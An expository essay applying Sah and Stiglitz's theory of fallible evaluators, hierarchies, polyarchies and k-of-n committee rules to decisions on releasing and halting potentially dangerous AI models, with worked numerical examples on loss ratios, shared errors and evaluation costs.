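# Polyarchy and Hierarchy in Fallible Organizations: Approving and Halting Dangerous AI Models

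## Fallible evaluators and two ways of combining their verdicts

Organizations often want more than one person to judge an important proposal. A bank may ask two officers to sign a large loan, and an AI company may want both its safety team and its board to agree before releasing a model to the public. Each evaluator can make two kinds of mistake, approving something harmful or rejecting something good. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how the rule for combining verdicts affects the organization's mistakes, even when the people and their abilities stay the same.

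Suppose a company that releases a model on one signature is considering requiring two. A dangerous model would then have to get past two people, so in that sense the release becomes safer. But the second signatory will sometimes refuse a safe model, and under the new rule one refusal is enough to stop it. The reduction in danger and the number of safe releases blocked both depend on how often each signatory approves dangerous models and refuses safe ones.

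### A shared goal, imperfect judgment, and a yes or a no

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) examines why a market economy and a bureaucratic one perform differently. Standard theory offered little help with this question. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a short article Sah and Stiglitz published in 1985, criticizes the usual model for assuming that a manager looks up the right technique in a book of blueprints and never makes a mistake. Their own analysis starts from the assumption that people make mistakes. If one firm in a market turns down a profitable idea, another may take it up, but if a single agency makes the decision and rejects the idea, nobody uses it. Bad ideas also get more chances in a market.

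Sah's survey of this work, *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), gives photocopying as an example. When the technology became feasible, almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for it. Xerox saw one, and its approval alone was enough for the technology to go ahead. If there had been only one company in the business, it would probably have rejected photocopying.

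*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presented the full version of the argument two years after the working paper. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended it to committees. All these models make the same assumptions about the evaluators.

The evaluators all want good projects accepted and bad ones rejected, whereas theories of voting usually ask how to combine different preferences. Sah and Stiglitz explain that evaluators disagree only because each has different and incomplete information. They left incentives out of the models on purpose, partly because economists had already studied them at length and partly to show that an organization can go wrong even if all its members mean well. If a company's board and an outside regulator want different things, the models therefore cover only the part of their disagreement that comes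 from honest error.

People also judge imperfectly. Sah attributes this mainly to limited time and effort. A person can extract only part of the relevant information from the available data, and has to choose which questions to ask. More time may help, but a late decision can be worth less than an early one. They also have biases that neither they nor their colleagues notice.

Finally, each member passes on only a verdict, yes or no. Pooling everything the members know would be better, but Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, doubts that people can do this, because no one can pass on everything they know and communication introduces errors. Sah and Stiglitz therefore use yes-or-no verdicts as a simplified first case of a richer theory. Real reviewers write reports and argue with one another, so the assumption is too strong for most committees. It fits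 better where busy people sign off on a document that others have prepared.

### Series and parallel

An evaluator is a person, team or body that approves or rejects proposals. It approves a good proposal with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2. A perfect evaluator would have p1 = 1 and p2 = 0. A fallible evaluator with some skill has p1 below 1 and p2 above 0, with p1 greater than p2.

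Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of arranging evaluators, and their 1984 paper uses an analogy from electrical circuits. A relay is a switch that a signal opens or closes. If two relays are in series, one after the other on the same wire, current flows only when both close. If they are in parallel, on separate branches that rejoin, current flows when either one closes. Wiring in series protects against a relay that closes when it should stay open, and wiring in parallel protects against one that stays open when it should close.

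A **hierarchy** is a set of evaluators in series, where a proposal passes only if all of them approve. Each evaluator therefore has a veto, meaning it can block a proposal alone. In the 1984 version, a first bureau reviews every project and forwards the ones it approves to a second bureau, which makes the final choice.

A **polyarchy** is a set of evaluators in parallel, where a proposal passes if any one of them approves it. With two firms, a project arrives at one and, if rejected, goes to the other, which does not know about the rejection. Sah describes this as giving the project a second chance, whereas a hierarchy adds a second hurdle.

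Between these two lies the committee with a **k-of-n rule**, under which a proposal passes if at least k of the n evaluators approve. If each of them approves a given proposal with chance p, independently of the others, the committee accepts it with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term of the sum is the chance that exactly j members approve, and the sum runs over j from k to n. Setting k = n gives the hierarchy's rule, unanimity, and setting k = 1 gives the polyarchy's. With two evaluators, the formula simplifies to p² for k = 2 and p(2 − p) for k = 1.

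A committee that needs unanimity and a hierarchy of the same size thus accept any given proposal with the same probability. But every committee member reads every proposal, while the second evaluator in a hierarchy reads only those the first has approved. Sah and Stiglitz treat the two forms separately because the committee's extra reading takes time and money.

In this model, a hierarchy is any arrangement in which every evaluator must approve a project, whatever their ranks. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a revised draft of the 1984 paper, call one bureau "lower" and the other "higher", but swapping the two leaves the formula unchanged because it contains only their joint approval. Three regulators of equal standing form a hierarchy if a firm needs a licence from each. A company does not become one because its chief executive can approve a project over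 a subordinate's objection. Sah and Stiglitz also reject a looser use of the word, for a central authority that may organize itself in any way it likes. Such an authority can always do at least as well as any fixed structure because it can copy that structure, so calling it superior is true by definition and explains nothing.

"Polyarchy" is better known from political science. Robert Dahl (1984) recalls in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* that he and Charles Lindblom introduced the word into the modern discipline in 1953, reviving an old term for government by many. Dahl used it for political systems commonly called democracies, with features such as near-universal suffrage, fair elections and the freedom to form opposition parties. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy requires none of these features. For example, two investors form one if either can fund a start-up without asking the other.

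### Two evaluators at work

Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator approves 80% of good proposals (p1 = 0.8) and 20% of bad ones (p2 = 0.2), and that 100 good and 100 bad proposals come in.

In a hierarchy, the first evaluator passes 80 good proposals and 20 bad ones to the second. The second approves 80% of the good ones, which leaves 64, and 20% of the bad ones, which leaves 4. In a polyarchy, the first evaluator accepts the same 80 good proposals and 20 bad ones, and the second reviews the 20 good and 80 bad proposals that the first rejected. The second accepts 16 of each, so the polyarchy accepts 96 good proposals and 36 bad ones in total.

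| Arrangement | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 20% |
| Two in series (hierarchy) | 64% | 4% |
| Two in parallel (polyarchy) | 96% | 36% |

Requiring two signatures instead of one stops 16 of the 20 bad proposals that used to get through (four fifths), but it also stops 16 of the 80 good ones (one fifth). Whether the second signature is worth requiring depends on how many of the incoming proposals are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

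The two structures differ only when the evaluators disagree. Both accept a proposal with two approvals and reject one with two refusals. A proposal gets a split verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for good proposals and, with these figures, also 32% for bad ones. The polyarchy accepts all proposals with split verdicts, and the hierarchy rejects them all. Sah and Stiglitz therefore restate the choice between the two structures as whether an organization should go ahead when its evaluators are divided.

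For any p strictly between 0 and 1, p² is smaller than p, and p is smaller than p(2 − p). A hierarchy of two therefore accepts fewer proposals than a single evaluator, and a polyarchy of two accepts more, whether the proposals are good or bad. Compared with a single evaluator, each structure reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

The difference disappears when evaluators are perfect. Both formulas give 1 when p1 = 1, so every good proposal passes, and 0 when p2 = 0, so every bad one is rejected. Perfect evaluators always agree, so it doesn't matter how the organization would treat a split verdict. Sah and Stiglitz thought economists had paid so little attention to structure because their theories assumed that nobody errs.

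The arithmetic assumes that the two evaluators' mistakes are independent. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 is correct only if a bad proposal that has fooled the first evaluator is no more likely than any other bad proposal to fool the second. Evaluators who read the same flawed test report will make shared errors, meaning mistakes on the same case. If the second evaluator always repeats the first one's verdict, the acceptance rates stay at 80% and 20%. The example also holds p1 and p2 fixed, although someone who knows that a colleague will check the decision may sign more readily.

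### Two kinds of error, two decisions about an AI model

Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project a Type I error and accepting a bad one a Type II error. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a true hypothesis, so their labels fit if the evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the project is good. Many tests start from the opposite hypothesis, which swaps the labels. A drug trial, for example, usually starts from the hypothesis that the drug does not work, so approving a useless drug is a Type I error.

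Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, a study of mutual funds, numbers the two types of error as Sah and Stiglitz do but also gives them plainer names. An **error of commission** is taking an action one should not have taken, such as accepting a bad project. An **error of omission** is not taking an action one should have taken, such as rejecting a good project. Both definitions refer to the action under consideration, not to which mistake does more harm.

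This matters for AI models because a developer has to decide on two opposite proposals. Before release, the proposal is to make the model available. Once the model is running, someone may propose to halt it by withdrawing it from users or switching it off. Evaluators can wrongly accept or wrongly reject either proposal, so there are four possible errors.

| Decision | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe |
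|---|---|---|
| Whether to release it | Wrongful release: they release it (commission) | Wrongful refusal: they withhold it (omission) |
| Whether to halt it | Missed halt: they let it run on (omission) | Needless halt: they stop it (commission) |

The middle column lists the errors that leave a dangerous model in use. At release, that error is a commission, and a hierarchy makes it less frequent because every evaluator has to miss the danger before the model goes out. After release, it is an omission, and a hierarchy makes it more frequent because a single evaluator who misses the danger can prevent a halt. A company that requires two signatures for a release as a precaution, and the same two for a halt, makes a dangerous model harder to release but also harder to stop if it is released anyway.

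## How many approvals a release should need

A company deciding whether to require a second signature has to weigh the dangerous models it would stop against the safe ones it would block. Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for this in their 1986 comparison of hierarchy and polyarchy. The results below, including those for larger committees, treat each evaluator's error rates as fixed.

### Two evaluators who disagree

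Let α be the share of good proposals among those that come in, z1 the gain from accepting a good one, and z2 the loss from accepting a bad one. A rejected proposal brings neither gain nor loss. Two evaluators in parallel accept a proposal with probability p(2 − p), so the polyarchy's expected value per proposal is

$$Y_P = \alpha z_1\,p_1(2-p_1) - (1-\alpha)z_2\,p_2(2-p_2)$$

Two evaluators in series accept it with probability p², which gives the hierarchy

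$$Y_H = \alpha z_1\,p_1^2 - (1-\alpha)z_2\,p_2^2$$

Since p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p), the difference is

$$Y_P - Y_H = 2\left[\alpha z_1\,p_1(1-p_1) - (1-\alpha)z_2\,p_2(1-p_2)\right]$$

The polyarchy is better when this is positive, and the hierarchy is better when it is negative.

The term 2p(1 − p) is the probability of a mixed review, in which the two evaluators disagree. This is the only case in which the two structures differ. If accepting all proposals with mixed reviews would bring more gain than loss, the organization should accept them, as a polyarchy does. Otherwise it should reject them, as a hierarchy does. In their 1985 article, Sah and Stiglitz add that if a mixed review is good enough to go ahead, a proposal that the first evaluator has approved doesn't need a second review.

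Suppose that 95% of the models submitted for release are safe, and that releasing a dangerous one does 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. As before, each evaluator approves 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 950 are safe and 50 are dangerous. The two evaluators disagree on 32% of each group, which is 304 safe models and 16 dangerous ones. If a safe release gains one unit, releasing all 320 gains 304 units and loses 1,600, so the company should require both signatures.

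The comparison is simplest when good and bad proposals are equally common and the stakes are equal, so that α = 1/2 and z1 = z2. The sign of the difference then depends on

$$p_1(1-p_1) - p_2(1-p_2) = (p_1-p_2)(1-p_1-p_2)$$

Because p1 is larger than p2, the polyarchy does better exactly when p1 + p2 is below 1, which means that an evaluator is more likely to reject a good proposal than to approve a bad one. An approval from an evaluator this strict is strong evidence for a proposal, while a refusal is only weak evidence against it, so one approval and one refusal together favour the proposal. If the evaluators are lenient, the same split counts against it.

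| Evaluators | Good proposals with mixed reviews | Bad proposals with mixed reviews | Polyarchy accepts | Hierarchy accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.1) | 48% | 18% | 84% of good, 19% of bad | 36% of good, 1% of bad |
| Lenient (p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.4) | 18% | 48% | 99% of good, 64% of bad | 81% of good, 16% of bad |

With 100 good and 100 bad proposals and equal stakes, the strict pair earns 65 units in parallel and 35 in series. The lenient pair earns 35 in parallel and 65 in series.

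A polyarchy does better than a hierarchy over a narrower range of error rates when good proposals are rarer or bad ones do more damage. In the example with 95% safe models and a hundredfold loss, it does better only if p1(1 − p1) is more than about 5.3 times p2(1 − p2). Since p1(1 − p1) is at most 1/4, each evaluator must approve fewer than 5% of dangerous models for the polyarchy to do better. If p1 is 0.8, the limit is about 3%. Letting either of two people release a model alone would therefore make sense only if both almost never approved a dangerous one.

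Dangerous models also differ in how much harm they would do. Sah and Stiglitz allow for this by giving each project a value x, negative for a bad project, and an approval probability p(x), which rises with x. The polyarchy's expected value per project minus the hierarchy's is then twice the average of x·p(x)(1 − p(x)). A worse mix of projects does not always favour the hierarchy, because a worse project may also be easier to recognize. For example, a project that would lose 10 units and that each evaluator approves 20% of the time contributes −1.6 to the average, while one that would lose 20 units but is approved only 5% of the time contributes −0.95. A second required approval is most useful against models that are both very harmful and hard to tell from safe ones.

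### The loss ratio and the best number of approvals

Let h1 and h2 be the probabilities that a committee of n evaluators accepts a good and a bad proposal under a k-of-n rule. They come from the earlier formula for such committees, with p set to p1 and p2. The committee's expected value per proposal is αz1h1 − (1 − α)z2h2. In the 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz divide this by αz1, which does not depend on k, and choose k to maximize

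$$h_1 - \beta h_2, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-\alpha)z_2}{\alpha z_1}$$

The **loss ratio** β is the expected loss from accepting all bad proposals divided by the expected gain from accepting all good ones. At β = 1, accepting everything without review would break even. In the example, β is (0.05 × 100)/(0.95 × 1), or about 5.3, so releasing every model without review would lose more than five times what it gained.

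To find the best k, consider raising the requirement from k approvals to k + 1. The only proposals affected are those with exactly k approvals, which the committee used to accept and now rejects. It should keep accepting them if they bring more gain than loss, and that depends on how much more often a good proposal gets exactly k approvals than a bad one does. This likelihood ratio is

$$\ell(k)=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n-k}$$

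The likelihood ratio ℓ(k) rises with every additional approval, so the best rule requires the smallest number of approvals at which ℓ(k) reaches β. Sah and Stiglitz derive this rule as a pair of inequalities. Li and Hai (2026) restate it in terms of the likelihood ratio in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. For n = 2 and k = 1, the rule reduces to the comparison of mixed reviews above.

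Suppose the company has five evaluators with the same error rates, p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2. Each approval multiplies the ratio by 4, and each refusal divides it by 4.

| Approvals required | Likelihood ratio at exactly that many | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Value per proposal, in units of z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1/64 | 99.97% | 67.2% | −2.41 |
| 2 of 5 | 1/4 | 99.3% | 26.3% | −0.37 |
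| 3 of 5 | 4 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.61 |
| 4 of 5 | 64 | 73.7% | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| 5 of 5 | 1,024 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 0.31 |

Requiring four approvals out of five is the best rule, because three approvals give a ratio of 4, which is below the loss ratio of 5.3, and four give a ratio of 64, which is above it. Requiring only one or two is worse than never releasing anything, which has a value of zero.

Before any review, the odds that a submitted model is safe are 19 to 1. A vote of three to two for release multiplies them by 4, to 76 to 1, which is too low when releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. A vote of four to one would instead raise the odds to 1,216 to 1, which is high enough.

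If the company requires four approvals instead of three, it blocks about 195 more safe models and 2.6 more dangerous ones out of 1,000. It gives up 195 units of gain to avoid 256 units of loss. A fifth required approval blocks another 389 safe models and avoids only 32 units of loss. Unanimity releases fewer dangerous models, but it has less than half the value of requiring four out of five. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a theoretical note on the two pure structures, also concludes that either one is usually suboptimal.

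### When a majority is enough

Sah and Stiglitz prove that majority rule is optimal if β is 1 and evaluators are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one. With these five evaluators, it remains the best rule for any loss ratio between 1/4 and 4. The committee should require more than a majority if β is above 1 and its members approve bad proposals more often than they reject good ones. It should require less than a majority if both conditions are reversed. If one condition favors requiring more approvals and the other favors requiring fewer, the committee has to calculate the likelihood ratios.

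The number of approvals a release should need also depends on which errors the evaluators tend to make, as the strict and lenient evaluators from the earlier table show. With β at 5.3, a committee of five strict evaluators should require three approvals, because ℓ(2) is 3.2 and ℓ(3) is 43. A committee of five lenient evaluators should require all five, because ℓ(4) is only 4.3. The balanced evaluators needed four. To choose a sensible rule, a company therefore needs to consider both the stakes and some record of how its evaluators go wrong.

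An organization may be able to change its evaluators' balance of errors instead of changing the approval rule. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of decisions shared between people and machines, points out that people may be hard to train to a particular balance, whereas a developer can set it in a machine-learning model. With a stricter automated evaluator, the same committee could work with fewer approvals.

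Better evaluators can also justify a lower requirement. If each one approved 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, a vote of three to two would have a likelihood ratio of 9. That exceeds the loss ratio of 5.3, so three approvals would be enough. Sah and Stiglitz find that when the two error rates are equal, the best rule moves towards a majority as evaluators improve. With β above 1, this means requiring fewer approvals, because the committee no longer needs to reject so many good proposals to keep out bad ones.

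A larger share of bad proposals has the opposite effect. It raises β, so proposals that were just worth accepting no longer are. With the five balanced evaluators and a loss of 100 times the gain, the best rule requires three approvals if fewer than 3.8% of submitted models are dangerous, four if the share is between 3.8% and 39%, and all five if it is higher. Li and Hai prove that a higher loss ratio never calls for fewer approvals, even if the evaluators differ in skill or make shared errors. They assume that the voting pattern stays the same when the rule changes, which may not hold if evaluators adjust their standards to the rule.

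Li and Hai also tested the choice of threshold on 28 language models. The models replied "approve" or "reject" to factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions, all with known correct verdicts. Li and Hai estimated error rates on half the items, used them to choose a threshold k for each committee, and measured the losses on the other half. Choosing k by the stakes, while treating errors as independent, reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority rule, from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. They tried loss ratios only from 0.25 to 4, so the result supports choosing k by the stakes in ordinary screening but gives no direct evidence about decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

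### Catastrophic losses

For the five balanced evaluators, unanimity is the best rule when β is between 64 and 1,024. Above 1,024, even five approvals do not justify a release. If 95% of submitted models are safe, β reaches 64 when the loss is 1,216 times the gain, and 1,024 when the loss is 19,456 times the gain.

Sah and Stiglitz exclude the second case by assuming that some rule gives the committee a positive profit, so their formula gives unanimity as the best rule however large β becomes. Li and Hai also compare only rules that require between 1 and n approvals. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary business, since a company that should reject every project has no reason to employ reviewers. But a company deciding whether to release a potentially catastrophic AI model cannot rely on that assumption, and has to compare the best voting rule with not releasing at all.

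Sah and Stiglitz assume that the organization knows the size and probability of such a loss, but neither is settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how uncertainty about a model's effects after release makes deployment decisions particularly difficult. It also lists getting developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently as an open problem. The next table shows the best rule for the same five evaluators under different assumptions. The columns give the loss from a dangerous release as a multiple of the gain from a safe one.

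| Share of submitted models that are dangerous | Loss 100 times the gain | Loss 10,000 times | Loss 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 of 5 (β = 0.1) | 4 of 5 (β = 10) | 5 of 5 (β = 1,001) |
| 1% | 3 of 5 (β = 1.0) | 5 of 5 (β = 101) | No release (β = 10,101) |
| 5% | 4 of 5 (β = 5.3) | 5 of 5 (β = 526) | No release (β = 52,632) |
| 20% | 4 of 5 (β = 25) | No release (β = 2,500) | No release (β = 250,000) |

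Some of the disagreement doesn't change which rule is best. Li and Hai suggest taking a plausible range for the loss ratio and checking which thresholds remain optimal across it. Requiring four of five approvals is best for any β between 4 and 64. If two board members agree that 5% of models are dangerous, but one thinks a dangerous release would cost 80 times the gain and the other thinks 1,200 times, they should choose the same rule. Someone who puts the loss at a million times the gain should oppose any release based on these evaluators' votes, so adjusting the threshold will not resolve their disagreement with the other two.

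The company could instead average over the competing estimates. The expected value of each rule depends on the expected loss, so a small chance of an enormous loss can dominate the calculation. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that the board gives a 90% chance to a loss of 100 and a 10% chance to a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is 10,090 and β is about 531, so a release should need unanimous approval. If the larger loss is a million, β is about 5,300 and the company should not release the model. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the estimate that the board thinks is probably wrong. That is awkward, because the extreme estimate usually has the least evidence behind it, and whoever supplies it effectively decides the outcome. But leaving it out gives it a probability of zero, which may be even harder to defend.

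A better argument for leaning towards strictness when the loss ratio is in doubt is that being too strict can never lose more than the value of the safe models withheld, while the loss from being too lenient grows with the size of the catastrophe. If β is really 1 and the company requires unanimity instead of a majority, it gives up about 56% of the gain from releasing every safe model. If β is really 10,000 and it requires four of five approvals, its expected loss is 66 times that gain. Even unanimity does not make the release worthwhile at β = 10,000, because the expected loss is still nearly three times that gain.

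These limits also depend heavily on p2. If each evaluator approves 30% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the loss ratio above which unanimous approval no longer justifies a release falls from 1,024 to about 135, though four of five remains the best rule at a ratio of 5.3. Evaluators would need a long record of dangerous models to tell 20% from 30%, and no such record exists for catastrophic ones. The calculation is therefore least reliable when the potential losses are largest, even before allowing for shared errors.

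Rare harms make p2 worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same decision rule to red-teaming, where testers try to make a model cause harm. Suppose a regulator considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The testers would need at least 915 tests without a failure to justify deployment if the harm rate is one in 100. They would need 92,097 if it is one in 10,000, which the paper describes as out of reach of existing practice.

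Five approvals are weak evidence of safety when a model's harm is too rare for the tests to detect reliably. In the five-evaluator model, five approvals give a likelihood ratio of 1,024, which would seem more than enough for this regulator, whose loss ratio is 100. Now suppose each evaluator runs a separate set of 1,000 tests on a model that causes harm once in 10,000. About 90% of the time, the tests will show no harm, and the evaluator will judge the model as if it were safe. The likelihood ratio from five approvals is then only about 1.6. For such a model, stronger tests would help more than a stricter voting rule.

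If a refusal only postpones a release, the gain z1 is the benefit lost through the delay, not the model's whole value. If the delay loses a tenth of that value, the loss ratio in the main example rises from 5.3 to 53, and requiring four approvals out of five is still best. If it loses only a twentieth, the ratio is 105 and the committee should be unanimous. Being able to release a safe model later is therefore a reason to be stricter now, provided that the extra time produces better evidence.

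The parties may also disagree about whose losses to count. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where a catastrophe would hurt leader and follower equally. Each developer then faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first, so making that loss larger does not deter anyone from deploying. This result depends on the danger being the same whoever deploys first. A developer that reasons this way will use a much lower β than a regulator who counts the harm to everyone, and the two will want different rules even if they agree about every fact.

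Finally, a company often has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI company that can give a new model to those defending computer systems before attackers can use it. Across the successive models examined, this restricted pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, with 95% for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. These numbers depend on the estimates used in the game for how quickly each side can exploit or repair a weakness, but a third option changes the voting problem whatever the exact numbers are.

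Suppose a restricted release brings 30% of the gain from a full release and 2% of the loss. In the main example, its loss ratio is 0.35, and three approvals are enough to justify it. Moving from a restricted to a full release adds the remaining 70% of the gain and 98% of the loss, a loss ratio of 7.4, which requires four approvals. The committee could then give models with three approvals a restricted release and those with four or five a full one. This raises the value per proposal from 0.67 to 0.72, because some safe models that the four-of-five rule would have withheld now reach some users.

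## What more evaluators can achieve, and the limit set by shared errors

With a fixed team, a company can reduce wrongful releases only by refusing more safe models. Adding evaluators may let it reduce both errors at once. How much both errors fall depends on how often the evaluators make the same mistake about the same model.

### Large committees with independent errors

When many independent evaluators judge a model, the share who approve it is close to each evaluator's probability of approving it. With the usual values of p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2, about 80% of a large committee approves a safe model and about 20% approves a dangerous one. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large enough committee therefore makes almost no mistakes if the share of approvals it requires, k/n, is between p2 and p1. Majority rule meets this condition here, so both error rates fall as the committee grows.

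| Evaluators, majority rule | Safe models refused | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The number of approvals required has to grow with the committee. If all 21 evaluators must approve, the company releases fewer than 1% of safe models. If any one of the 21 can approve a release alone, it releases more than 99% of dangerous ones. Majority rule can also fail. If each evaluator approves only 40% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, a large committee deciding by majority would refuse nearly every model. Requiring approval from a quarter of the evaluators instead would let the committee release most safe models and refuse most dangerous ones.

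In 1956 Edward Moore and Claude Shannon proved that a circuit of unreliable relays can be made as reliable as its designer likes, provided that it contains enough of them. Sah and Stiglitz restate the theorem for organizations. A suitable k-of-n committee acts as a single member of a larger committee with the same rule, which can in turn be a member of a still larger one. With two-of-three committees, each step changes an error rate of e to 3e² − 2e³. An initial error rate of 20% falls to 10.4% with three evaluators, 3.0% with nine and 0.3% with 27.

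Sah and Stiglitz reply that this perfection comes from the unlimited number of components, and that the arrangement adds nothing. A simple majority of nine errs 2.0% of the time, less often than the nested committee of the same size. Since every evaluation uses resources, no organization can eliminate its errors this way, and Sah and Stiglitz argue that it shouldn't try.

### What the extra evaluations cost

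A committee of n members needs n evaluations for every proposal, but a hierarchy needs fewer because a refused proposal goes no further. If each evaluator approves a given proposal with probability p, the hierarchy's expected number of evaluations is

$$1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{n-1}=\frac{1-p^n}{1-p}$$

In a polyarchy a proposal moves on only after a refusal, so 1 − p takes the place of p:

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

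With five evaluators and the usual error rates, the three forms need the following numbers of evaluations.

| Form | Safe model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 5 | 5 |
| Hierarchy | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Polyarchy | 1.2 | 3.4 |

If 95% of submitted models are safe, the hierarchy needs about 3.3 evaluations per model and the polyarchy about 1.4. Both need fewer evaluations than the committee, and Sah and Stiglitz show that this advantage grows as evaluations become more expensive. Delay can reverse the advantage, because committee members can all review a model at the same time, whereas a hierarchy releases a model only after n reviews in sequence.

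The cost of an evaluation also affects how large a committee should be. The next table uses the main example, in which 95% of models are safe and a dangerous release does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Cost and value are in units of the gain from one safe release.

| Cost of one evaluation | Best committee | Value per proposal after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 of 10 | 0.69 |
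| 0.05 | 4 of 6 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 4 | 0.24 |

As evaluations become more expensive, the best committee has fewer members and requires fewer approvals, but the number of members falls by more. Sah and Stiglitz derive the same pattern for committees in general, using an approximation that treats both numbers as continuous. In their model, a higher evaluation cost also lowers the best number of levels in a hierarchy and of units in a polyarchy. A better mix of proposals calls for fewer levels in a hierarchy but more units in a polyarchy.

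Even an expensive evaluation of a major AI model may cost much less than 2% of what the release is worth. If cost were the only limit, the committee could then be much larger than ten.

### Structures between the two extremes

Organizations can also combine series and parallel review. Suppose a company has two teams of two, and a model passes if both members of either team approve it. This structure accepts 87% of safe models and 7.8% of dangerous ones, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator. If the second team reviews only models the first did not pass, the whole process takes about 2.4 evaluations per model.

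Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, study such structures in general. They prove how to build the most reliable one from a given number of people, and apply the method to a bank. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, also find that the best design can be more permissive than a hierarchy and stricter than a polyarchy. That design would not be the best at avoiding either errors of commission or errors of omission.

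If evaluators are equally skilled and err independently, the number of approvals contains all the information their verdicts give about a proposal, so no way of combining those verdicts can be worth more, before costs, than the best k-of-n rule. The main benefit a mixed structure can offer is fewer evaluations. At a loss ratio of 1, the two teams of two are worth exactly as much as the best committee of four and use about 1.6 fewer evaluations per model. At the main example's ratio of 5.3, they are worth 0.43 per proposal before costs, compared with 0.64 for requiring three approvals out of four.

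The largest savings come from stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, works out the best way to do this when each evaluation has a cost. After each verdict, the organization updates the probability that the proposal is good. It accepts if the probability is above an upper limit, rejects if it is below a lower one, and otherwise asks for another evaluation. The limits move closer together as fewer evaluators remain. They are also closer together when evaluations cost more, because another opinion then has to be more useful to justify its cost.

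For example, a company could keep asking evaluators until the numbers of approvals and refusals differ by three. With the usual error rates, it would make the wrong decision 1.5% of the time and need 4.8 evaluations on average. A majority committee needs 11 members to match that accuracy. A hierarchy also stops early, but at the first refusal, which is weak evidence when each evaluator refuses 20% of safe models.

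Koh also finds that, if the evaluators' error rates are fixed, a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is the best possible structure only at the smallest team size at which reviewing is worthwhile. In the main example, a release needs two approvals to be justified, so a hierarchy of two is best for a team of two. Because numbers of people must be whole, unanimity is still best for a team of three, but requiring three approvals is better for a team of four. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a note by Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan, measures robustness as the largest change in size that leaves the best structure unchanged. Koh reports that they found it to be very small for both pure forms.

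Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, also lets the organization choose how strict its evaluators are, and so comes to a very different conclusion. He finds that if each member has a cost, only the pure forms can be best: a hierarchy when the loss ratio is above 1, and a polyarchy when it is below 1. He argues that organizations of different sizes do equally well before costs, so the smallest is best once costs are included.

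That step looks wrong, because a larger committee with a suitable threshold has more evidence. Suppose each evaluator sees a normally distributed score and, at a neutral standard, errs 20% of the time in each direction. At a loss ratio of 1.1, a majority of three earns 78% of the gain from accepting every good proposal. A hierarchy of three earns 73% and a hierarchy of four earns 77%, even if each hierarchy uses its best standard. Pure forms make sense for very small teams, but neither of Koh's papers gives a convincing reason to prefer them for larger ones.

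*The hybrid confirmation tree* tests a sequential structure that includes a machine. A person and an AI system first judge a case independently. If they agree, their verdict is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let pH be the probability that a person is right and pM the probability that the machine is. The tree is then right with probability

$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

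If both probabilities are 0.8, this is 89.6%, the same as for a majority vote of three people. The tree needs 1.32 human decisions on average, compared with 2.32 for the majority vote if the third person decides only when the first two disagree.

The study used six existing datasets: two on skin cancer diagnosis, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether a defendant would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers took pairs of human verdicts, put the machine's verdict between them and checked the outcome against the known answer. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six datasets, with gains ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer datasets. It also used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

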